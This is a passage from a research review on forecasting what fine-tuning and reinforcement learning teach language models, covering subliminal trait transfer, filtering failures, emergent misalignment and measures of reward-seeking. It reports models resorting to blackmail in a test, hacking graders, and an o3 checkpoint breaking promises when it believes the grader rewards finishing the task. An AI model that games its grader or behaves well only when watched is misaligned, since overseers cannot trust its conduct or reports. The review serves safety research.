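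$$d \cdot \eta J^\top J d = \eta\,\|Jd\|^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The student's value of $L_T$ changes by $-(\eta/\epsilon)\|Jd\|^2$, so it either gets better at expressing a love of cats or stays the same.

For example, let $d$ be (0.2, 0.1) and $J$ be (1, −1). The outputs then differ by 0.1, and with $\eta = 1$ the student moves by (0.1, −0.1). Its second parameter moves in the wrong direction, but the inner product of its step with $d$ is still positive, at 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. This argument doesn't depend on the content of the data, but it requires a shared starting point. Without one, the difference between the outputs is not $Jd$, and the inner product no longer contains the square $(Jd)^2$.

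*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the result from the one-step formula and applies it to a second experiment by Cloud and colleagues. A small network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns the digits. The student imitates only the extra outputs, on images of random noise, yet classifies digits far better than chance. According to the derivation, more extra outputs should transmit more of what the teacher learned, and noise should work better than real images because it engages more of the network. Experiments confirmed both, but researchers already knew about these effects and were looking for an explanation.

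The theorem covers one small step. As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, it does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's movement, particularly if the teacher has moved far. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured this alignment in the digit experiment and found that it was weak but positive throughout training and helped to cause the transfer. So in this setting, the one-step account gives the right direction for the whole run.

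Results for language models are less consistent. Most experiments on open models train a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original parameters unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to these adapters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer when training changed all the parameters of three models, and none with plain gradient steps instead of Adam. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model after training all its parameters with plain gradient steps at a much higher learning rate. So neither adapters nor Adam is necessary, though they may make the effect easier to produce.

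Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student must share a starting point. They fine-tuned teachers to favour an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and counted the students that gave that animal a higher probability than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
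| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
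| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All these counts are far above chance, so traits can pass between models with different starting weights. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient but not a necessary condition. Transfer is usually much weaker without a shared model, but one student with different starting weights and data order gained 61 points. For OLMo, a shared corpus mattered slightly more than shared starting weights, which the theorem does not predict.

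Some of this transfer can occur through the overall frequencies of the teacher's numbers alone. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies but no connection to the prompt or to each other. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer within the same model in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. The result counts against *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which treats the teacher as essentially a random network and predicts that small changes to the data will destroy the signal. However, shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in earlier experiments on other models, so what carries it may differ between models.

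A teacher's behaviour also does not fully predict what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that made them favour bears. Teachers trained with the relevant statements at the start of each document were about as biased as those trained with them at the end, but passed on much less of the bias. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than it acquires the teacher's own trait.

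Models increasingly learn from text written by other models, so a trait might pass down a whole chain of them. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this over ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour owls and had each write number sequences. They kept only the outputs that contained nothing but digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy then wrote the numbers used to train the next generation.

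The teachers named the owl in every test answer. The first students named it in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never named it in 300 attempts. If each generation had kept 55.6% of the previous rate, the tenth would have named the owl in only 0.3% of answers. Most of the drop came in the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers.

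Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's internal activity had shifted in the direction typical of the teachers. This shift faded even more slowly. At generation $k$ it was proportional to $k^{-0.11}$, so doubling the length of the chain reduces it by about 7%. They fitted the curve to the first seven generations, and it predicted 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 of the teacher's value for the next three, where the measured values were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575. The theorem can't be used to predict these values because it gives the direction of transfer but not its rate.

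With an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the tenth generation of students never mentioned owls, but the shift in their internal activity was still present. Adding that shift to the original model's activity made it name the owl in about 19% of answers under the same empty prompt. A behavioural test that used only an empty prompt would therefore have missed the shift in these students.

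The decay rates apply only to this set-up. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because much of their output passed the filter. The share that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, although all eight named the owl every time. Each generation also started from the same original model, which is the condition most favourable to transfer.

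### Why removing the bad examples often fails

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the training stage in which a model learns from example answers. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) reports that removing the examples responsible for a trait works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove the trait. The researchers studied habits of Gemini models, including doubting that the year is really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training set and varied only the source of the answers. Both habits appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not with the original OLMo answers or answers from two other models.

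The researchers then looked for the responsible examples. For date confusion, these were the prompts whose answers mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the prompts whose answers involved role-play. Each set made up about 5–10% of the total. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's removed the habit, but dropping the prompts altogether had almost no effect.

The one-step formula suggests why. A model's final behaviour reflects the sum of the pushes from all its examples, weighted by the kernel. Suppose that each of 25,000 examples raises the log-odds of a habit by 0.0001. Together they add 2.5, which raises the habit from 1% to 11% of answers. Removing a tenth of the examples would still leave it at 8.7%. Dropping examples only removes their pushes, but replacing the answers adds pushes in the opposite direction, on prompts where the kernel is large. This explanation is plausible,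 but nobody has measured the kernels in the experiment.

Google DeepMind regards the result as evidence against plain subliminal learning, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not start from the same parameters. Tang and colleagues found that some transfer occurs even without shared starting parameters, which weakens that argument. Stronger evidence is that students doubted the date less often than their teachers but used blackmail more often, so they were not simply copying each trait in proportion to how often their teachers showed it.

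Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found the same problem in OLMo 3. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version on 25,000 examples and used several methods to score each example's likely contribution to seven habits. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feelings", but removing the top 10% did not stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid. Training only on coding problems also produced several of the habits, including a liberal lean.

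Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had already given the model an assistant character with these habits, and that almost any fine-tuning on chat brings it out. Refusal was the exception, since it did not appear after training on code alone and filtering did reduce it. So before filtering, a developer could test whether training on unrelated data also produces the habit. If it does, filtering will probably fail.

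### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can have broad effects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) recount this result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and report the same effect in other settings, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

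The narrow lesson "write bad code" fits the examples as well as the broad lesson "behave badly", so which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias. One proposed explanation for why it learns the broad one is that training reaches that solution more easily and that the solution is more stable. In the free energy formula, two solutions with equal loss differ by $\Delta\lambda \log n$. If the narrow solution's coefficient $\lambda$ were higher by 5, because it also has to encode when to behave well, then 6,000 examples would favour the broad solution by about 43 nats. This assumes that the narrow solution has the higher coefficient, which a fair test would have to establish.

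Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They trained models on bad medical advice, and had to add a penalty for changing behaviour elsewhere to get a model that was bad only at medicine. The broad solution, learned without the penalty, achieved a lower loss for a parameter change of the same size, and random disturbances harmed it less. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution drifted towards the broad one. This is good evidence for both halves of the explanation, at least for small added adapters and vectors. But like the free energy formula, the comparison requires both solutions, so developers cannot yet use it to predict which new datasets will have broad effects.

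Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to undo the broad solution and restore good behaviour. But harmless data do not always prevent the problem. In a test of their filters, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and the model still gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. If the broad solution raises the loss on ordinary conversations, the mixture should have favoured the narrow one. Perhaps the conversations were too unlike the test questions to distinguish the two solutions.

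Filtering worked well in this case. Removing the 6,000 examples that another language model ranked worst reduced the rate to zero, compared with 13.9% after removing 6,000 at random. The harmful data came from a single recognisable source, and the model did not show the behaviour without them. Neither was true of most of the habits for which filtering worked poorly.

A developer would also like to know when during fine-tuning the model's behavior will change. If bad code and bad advice share internal features, the kernel explanation suggests that side effects would begin with the first steps. Competition between solutions suggests a more sudden change later. Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, located the change by comparing the distribution of a model's outputs at different points in fine-tuning to find where it shifted fastest. They also asked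 a language model to judge the outputs on aspects described in plain English, such as alignment or verbosity, and calculated how much of the total shift each aspect captures. For example, if the two distributions differ by 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of misaligned answers rises from 2% to 22%, alignment captures 0.20 of the 0.50, or 40%.

Arnold and Lörch found a rapid transition in which the model's behaviour changed after the size of the gradient peaked. This agrees with the order of events proposed in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*. A developer who sees such a peak should keep testing later checkpoints, because the model may still behave well at the peak.

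## Predicting what reinforcement learning makes more common

Developers can read a fixed set of fine-tuning examples before training a model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own examples, called rollouts, so a forecast has to start from what the model already tends to write and which rollouts score well. The aim is to predict how common a trait becomes, where a trait is any property that a rollout either has or lacks, such as an apology, a shortcut in the code or a remark about how the answer will be graded.

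### The selection equation

Suppose that each unit of training multiplies the probability of every rollout $y$ by a factor that depends only on its reward $r(y)$, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\, r(y)}$$

As *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out, updates of this kind have the same algebra as Bayes' rule, with reward in the role of evidence. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts with the trait, and let $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ be the average rewards with and without it. For small steps, adding up the changes over all rollouts with the trait gives

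$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p(1-p)(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

Biologists use the same equation, called the replicator equation, for the spread of a gene. The factor $p(1-p)$ disappears if we follow the log-odds instead:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \eta\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

If the average reward is 0.6 for rollouts with the trait and 0.5 for the others, and $\eta$ is 1, the log-odds grow by 0.1 per unit of training. A trait that starts at 1% has log-odds of −4.6, so it reaches 9% after 23 units, 50% after 46 and 99% after 92. Someone who reads 20 rollouts at the start has an 82% chance of not seeing the trait.

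The equation also predicts which traits decline. Many graders give 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an advantage of 0.1 over abstaining. A model that abstained on half of such questions would abstain on 1% of them 46 units later. In practice, RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer, tends to make models abstain less and sound more confident.

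Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause higher reward. If careful rollouts earn more reward and also mention the grader more often than careless ones, training will make both the care and the mentions more common. But the trait has to correlate with reward among answers to the same prompt, because common RL algorithms compare each rollout with others for that prompt. A trait that merely appears more often on easy questions isn't reinforced by their high scores.

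Measuring the advantage of a rare trait takes many rollouts. With pass-or-fail rewards, the average reward over 100 rollouts that have the trait has a standard error of about 0.05, which is too large to establish a gap of 0.1 with much confidence. Halving the error takes 400 such rollouts, and if only 1% of rollouts have the trait, that means collecting 40,000.

### How plain policy gradients differ

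Real training doesn't multiply the probabilities of rollouts directly. It changes parameters, and the simplest case already behaves differently. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies a policy with a separate score for each possible output, turned into probabilities by the softmax. A plain policy gradient moves each score by

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = \eta\,\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

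where $\pi_i$ is the output's probability and $r_i - \bar r$ is its advantage over the average reward. The extra factor $\pi_i$ is there because the model can only learn from an output when it writes it.

With two outputs, one showing the trait and one not, the log-odds now grow at the rate $2p(1-p)$ times the old one. For a trait at 1%, that is a fiftieth of the speed. The delay depends heavily on how rare the trait is at the start:

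| Starting frequency | Time to 50%, selection equation | Time to 50%, plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 units | 541 units |
| 0.1% | 69 units | 5,064 units |

A trait that is ten times rarer takes 1.5 times as long under the selection equation and more than nine times as long under the plain gradient. A language model matches neither case exactly, because its outputs share parameters and optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient. A plot of the trait's log-odds against training time can still help distinguish the two. If the trait's advantage is constant, the selection equation should give a straight line, while the plain gradient should give a curve that steepens until the trait reaches 50%.

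The selection equation and the plain gradient also make different predictions about traits that don't affect the reward. Suppose a model succeeds in one way 2% of the time, in another way 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Both ways of succeeding earn a reward of 1, and failure earns 0. Under the selection equation, the ratio between the two ways stays at 2 to 1. Under the plain gradient, the more common way gets larger updates, so the ratio grows, reaching about 50 to 1 by the time the model succeeds 99% of the time. Geodesic proves that the ratio always grows as long as failures remain possible, and calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer".

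A better-rewarded output can fall behind for the same reason. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts at a task earn 0.8 on average and a hack that fools the grader earns 1. Suppose the model starts with 5% honest attempts, 1% hacks and 94% failures. The average reward is 0.05, and the score for honest attempts rises at 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375, about four times as fast as the score for hacks. The model learns the honest solution first, but the hack has the higher reward and replaces it with enough further training. A developer who stops early could wrongly conclude that longer training would also be safe.

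Chance also affects which traits become more common, because in practice an algorithm estimates the gradient from a small group of rollouts per prompt. A trait that appears in 1% of rollouts is absent from 92% of groups of eight, so whether it is reinforced early is partly luck. In Geodesic's simulations with small groups and large steps, runs from the same starting point ended with quite different mixtures of behaviour. Some runs learned the hack even though the exact gradient from their starting point would have favoured honest work throughout.

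Graders usually have access to a model's actions but not its reasons for them. Geodesic therefore also considers an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking that complete the training tasks equally well but lead to different behaviour in new situations. Which one becomes dominant depends on which was more common at the start, and the reward curves look identical either way. A related method, latent policy gradients, tries to predict an RL agent's behaviour in new situations from its training pipeline.

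Geodesic presents these models, which have three outputs and one task, as aids to intuition. But developers can easily apply the idea in practice by sampling the starting checkpoint before RL begins and recording how often each trait that matters appears, including traits the grader ignores.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

We have so far assumed a constant reward gap, but training tends to close it. Suppose that, on a single prompt, 60% of rollouts with the trait are correct, compared with 50% of those without it. Pure selection removes wrong rollouts from both groups. Once only correct rollouts remain, the gap is gone, and a trait that started in 1% of rollouts has reached just 1.2%. To become dominant, a trait needs an advantage that lasts while everything else improves.

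*Physics of RL*, a blog post from March 2026, builds a toy model of this race. The trait is reward-seeking, meaning that the model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on the conclusion. *Physics of RL* writes the expected reward in one environment (a training task with its own grader) as a mixture:

$$R = p\,g + (1-p)\,h$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a reward-seeking rollout. The conditional skill $g$ is the expected reward when the model reasons about reward, and the conditional skill $h$ is the expected reward when it relies on local habits that suit this environment. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, at a rate set by the skill's learnability. Practice in one environment can transfer to others.

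In a single environment, reward-seeking can outcompete local habits if it starts with higher skill and they don't catch up too quickly, or if it starts with equal skill and improves faster.

More environments change the balance if reward-seeking transfers and local habits do not. A minimal version with plain policy gradients makes this calculable. Let $z$ be the log-odds of $p$ and $y$ the log-odds of $h$, and hold $g$ fixed:

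$$\frac{dz}{dt} = k\,p(1-p)(g-h), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = b\,(1-p)\,h(1-h)$$

The constant $b$ is the learnability of the local habits. With $N$ similar environments, $k = 1 + c(N-1)$, where $c$ is the fraction of each update to reward-seeking that carries over from one environment to another. Suppose $g$ is 0.8, $h$ starts at 0.2, $b$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.1. While reward-seeking is rare, the local habits take about 13 units of time to catch up, and the gap between $g$ and $h$, integrated over that time, is 3.9. For reward-seeking to grow from 1% to 50% in that time, $k$ times this integral must reach about 108, so $k$ must be at least 28, which requires roughly 270 environments. Starting from 0.1% requires about 2,600 environments.

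In this example, a trait that is ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* found the same kind of relation in simulations. The critical diversity, which is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins, forms a nearly straight line when plotted against the starting frequency on logarithmic scales. The pattern held when environments differed in difficulty and training in one transferred more to similar ones.

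The argument holds even if the total number of rollouts is fixed, because adding environments leaves fewer rollouts for each local habit, while a strategy that transfers is still reinforced by all of them. But it requires reward-seeking to transfer more than local habits do. If local habits also transferred at a rate of 0.1, both would speed up equally in the example, and no number of environments would favor reward-seeking. A developer applying the model therefore has to measure both transfer rates.

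Readers of the post objected that general usefulness doesn't single out reward-seeking. Arithmetic also transfers between environments, so varied training might favour ordinary competence instead. Another reader wanted the post's model to include how much training a skill takes to learn. Reasoning about the grader may be worthless without the local skill needed to act on it, and training would then do better to improve that skill directly. The post lists several of its own assumptions as unrealistic, including that progress in one conditional skill never helps the other.

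It also proposes experiments in which researchers would choose or construct environments where reasoning about reward helps, then fine-tune a model until it reasons this way often enough for RL to reinforce it. They would run RL on one environment at a time to measure skills and transfer, then train on larger sets of environments. If the theory is right, the starting frequency needed for reward-seeking to become dominant should fall as the number of environments grows.

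### Separating the causes of a trait's spread

A trait can spread without any reward advantage. When training on one prompt changes answers to another, through the kernel of the previous section, a trait may appear in rollouts that would otherwise have lacked it. The Price equation from evolutionary biology separates this from selection. In the form given by *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, the change in the average of a trait $z$ is

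$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{1}{\bar w}\,\mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \frac{1}{\bar w}\,\mathrm{E}[w\,\Delta z]$$

where $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies a rollout's probability. The covariance is selection. The other term, called transmission, covers changes in the trait itself.

For instance, suppose a trait starts at 1%, with $w$ equal to 1.1 for rollouts that have it and 1 for the rest. Selection raises it by 0.1 percentage points. If training also causes the trait to appear in 0.2% of the rollouts that lacked it, transmission adds 0.2 points. Two thirds of the rise then doesn't come from rewarding the trait, so a developer who corrected the grader would prevent only the other third. The equation holds whatever the cause of the change, so it can't be used to predict anything until someone supplies $w$ and $\Delta z$.

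This kind of transfer can also be beneficial. Researchers used RL to reward truthfulness, fairness and other good traits in realistic situations, and the models beat a baseline trained with the same amount of computing power on over 80% of more than 50 separate benchmarks.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a framework intended to put such causes on a common scale for language models. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. TSD quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several RL pipelines and models. It predicts that more varied training, with computing power held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. This agrees with the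 toy model.

Developers can use these predictions to choose the right remedy for a misaligned trait. If the trait spreads because the grader rewards it, they should correct the grader, but if it transfers from a few environments, they should change those environments. Training directly against the trait might hide it without removing what makes it spread. Apollo Research notes that qualitative arguments have dominated the discussion until now.

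### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

People often confuse reward-seeking with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes them with examples. A simple game-playing program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward but not seeking it, because it has no concept of reward. A model is seeking reward without hacking if it sees that it could cheat on the unit tests but solves the task properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating.

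As the second case shows, reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how its behaviour changed.

They did this by fine-tuning on invented articles, memos and training manuals, around 4,600 for each party whose preferences the documents described. One copy of a model learned, for example, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. If $R_1$ is the rate of single quotation marks in the first copy and $R_2$ the rate in the second, the measure is

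$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model's preference matches the grader's. Log-odds make the results comparable when one habit starts out much more common than another.

The two parties have to be opposed because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In a pilot experiment, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents about an invented EU law on coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and complied with it.

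To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three copies. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for two copies, but it showed the copy trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. They attribute this to that copy's training being too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the method is better at detecting changes in which party a model favours than at establishing which party it favours in absolute terms.

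The main experiment used four checkpoints from an RL run that trained a version of OpenAI's o3 for capability, without any safety training. For each checkpoint, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies to cover three coding habits, six pairs of parties and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour trended upwards during RL against all three other parties. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed much less. If later checkpoints had only learned the documents better, one would expect those gaps to grow as well.

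Coding style is harmless, so a further test examined honesty instead. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then needs that tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader is said to reward finishing the task | Breaks promise if the grader is said to reward honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

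The late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the higher rate before it saw any documents. Documents describing a lenient grader barely changed that rate, but documents describing an honest grader reduced it almost to zero. Such a model may therefore behave well only as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. A test involving falsified reports gave a similar result.

This is strong evidence that the late checkpoint's behaviour depended more on beliefs about the grader. The evidence about the cause is weaker. All four checkpoints come from one run, and the rise was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. The experiment also didn't measure how much reward such reasoning earned during training, so it doesn't test the selection equation, and any process that strengthened attention to the grader would be consistent with the results.

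The model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work which found that explicit reasoning about graders increased over the same o3 run. But on tasks designed to elicit reward-seeking, the share of transcripts with open reasoning about the grader was almost the same at the two checkpoints examined (30–32%). A model can also act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it, so a forecaster who counted only mentions of the grader could miss part of the change.

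Two models that Redwood Research trained to hack their rewards, independently of the study, provide some support for RL as a cause. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on one coding habit rose from 33 percentage points in the grader's favour in the original model to 86 in the hacker. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. In the companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues say that the difference between the models matches Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each had learned to hack.

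### An attempt with OLMo 3

Outsiders can't repeat the o3 experiment because OpenAI has not released the checkpoints. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on OLMo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was a project for an AI safety course, but vigji published the code, documents and outputs, so others can check it.

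The two studies differ in several ways. The o3 study followed one RL run through four stages, whereas vigji compared OLMo before and after RLVR. OLMo had already gone through fine-tuning and DPO, while the o3 checkpoints had no safety training. OpenAI's run was presumably also much larger and more varied. Finally, vigji taught the beliefs through small adapters, whereas Højmark and colleagues changed all of o3's parameters. That last difference can't be the whole explanation, because adapters were enough to reveal large gaps in gpt-oss-120b.

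The toy model predicts a null result for a run with too few environments or too little reward-seeking at the start. But nobody has measured OLMo's starting rate of reward-seeking, its transfer or its skill gap, so either outcome could have fit the theory. The result does rule out the claim that RLVR always produces a measurable increase in reward-seeking.

RL did change a related trait in the same family of models. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often models remark that they are being tested. The rate was about 1% in pretraining, rose during fine-tuning, collapsed during DPO and rose again during RLVR. It roughly doubled between versions 3 and 3.1 of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which differ only in that 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR. Repeating vigji's experiment on both versions would test whether longer RL is the missing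 factor. The collapse during DPO also shows that the stage just before RL can reset a trait's starting frequency, which is decisive in both toy models.

### New strategies or reweighted old ones

Selection can only amplify what a model already sometimes writes. If RL only selects among a model's outputs, a developer could list the possible outcomes of a run by sampling the starting checkpoint often enough. Researchers disagree about whether RL does more than select.

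The best evidence for reweighting comes from training with rewards unrelated to whether an answer was right. Qwen2.5 maths models trained this way improved by an amount comparable to the 29.1 percentage points gained with correct rewards, while OLMo and Llama models barely improved. Such rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out abilities that the Qwen models already had. The result is also hard to explain with the selection equation, which predicts no systematic change if the rewards are random, because no trait then has an advantage on average. Something in the algorithm or the starting model must have determined the direction of the change.

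Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Consider a problem that takes 20 steps, where the model gets each step right half of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so someone sampling the model would almost never see a solution. But it solves problems with five such steps 3% of the time, which gives RL correct solutions to reward. If training on those raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the 20-step problem 12% of the time. The complete solution is then new for practical purposes, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

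*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* takes this middle position. It attributes the gains from RL on unfamiliar tasks to new combinations of familiar steps, and argues that supervised fine-tuning often confines a model to the kinds of reasoning it has seen. On this view, a model's initial coverage (how much probability it gives to good outputs) limits what RL can build on at first, but doesn't limit what the model can eventually learn to do.

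Models trained with RLVR sometimes reason in strange or apparently meaningless language before giving a correct answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) suggests that this drift may be a sign that RL has gone beyond the starting model. In Koller's experiments, it arose specifically when the target behaviour could not be elicited from the base model without RL. The paper also proves that RLVR allows the drift to grow without limit, whereas supervised fine-tuning does not. This fits Geodesic's point about what graders have access to. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to readable and unreadable reasoning, while supervised examples specify every word.

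Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward, and suggests that developers of the most advanced models cannot make reasoning easier to monitor without losing performance. The size of the loss matters, because a developer might gladly give up half a percentage point of accuracy for readable reasoning. Knowing that there is a loss isn't enough to conclude that it is that small.

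On balance, RL seems to reweight single steps and habits, and by doing so it can produce whole strategies that the starting model would practically never write. Sampling before RL is therefore useful but limited. If a trait is absent from 10,000 rollouts, its frequency is probably below 0.03%. With a gain of 0.1 per unit, the selection equation would still bring a trait at 0.03% to half of all rollouts after 81 units, while the plain policy gradient would take over 16,000. A forecaster needs to know which equation is more accurate before being reassured by a trait's absence from the sample.

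### Two regularities of RL runs

Some forecasts need no account of individual traits. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, compared a model's score with its entropy, the average unpredictability of its next token. Without measures to preserve it, entropy falls quickly during RL, and the score $R$ follows the entropy $H$ closely:

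$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Two early checkpoints are enough to fit $a$ and $b$. If the score is 0.30 at an entropy of 0.6 nats and 0.45 at 0.3 nats, then $a$ is 0.318 and $b$ is 0.879. When the entropy reaches zero, the model always writes the same answer, so there are no other answers left to select. The formula predicts a score of $b - a$, or 0.56, at that point. A developer who considers this too low could stop the run.

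The selection equation explains why entropy usually falls. It implies

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(y),\, r(y)\big)$$

with $H$ now measured over whole rollouts. Entropy falls when the outputs that the model already favours also tend to be the ones that score well. That is normal for a capable model on familiar tasks. When the rewarded behaviour is rare, the covariance is negative and entropy rises first. In the case of two outputs, a trait that grows from 1% to 50% raises the entropy from 0.06 to 0.69 nats while the reward also rises. The formula should therefore fail in exactly the runs that discover something unusual. Its ceiling also depends on the algorithm. Cui and colleagues held back the updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, which kept the entropy up and led to better final scores.

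The other regularity is in how the parameters change. In experiments with eight language models and seven RL algorithms, a single dominant pattern in the change to each weight matrix accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, describing this pattern takes 8,192 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for the full change. The pattern also developed almost linearly over training, so researchers could extrapolate it from early checkpoints. This made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept over 96% of the reasoning performance.

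Linear change in the parameters doesn't mean linear change in behaviour. Assume that the log-odds of a trait rise by 1 for every 100 steps:

| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1.0% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 17% | 36% | 60% |

A straight line through the log-odds of the first two percentages gives the right percentage at step 500 if the reward gap stays the same, whereas a line through the percentages themselves gives about 9%. The gap will change if the developers change the grader or the mix of environments, or if the model's other responses come to earn similar rewards.

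The extrapolated parameters also need their own safety tests, because the 96% figure refers only to reasoning scores. A trait that the grader ignores could depend on the small part of the change that the extrapolation leaves out.

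## Predicting how errors accumulate over a long rollout

The parameters are fixed after training, so a forecast has to track the model's output as it grows. A common worry is that small errors add up until a long output is almost certain to fail.

### The compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, gave the best-known version of this argument at a New York University debate in 2023. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the slide. If each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, and errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

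$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 0.001 per step, a model completes 1,000 steps without an error 37% of the time and 10,000 steps almost never. With a rate of 0.0001, it completes 1,000 steps without an error 90% of the time.

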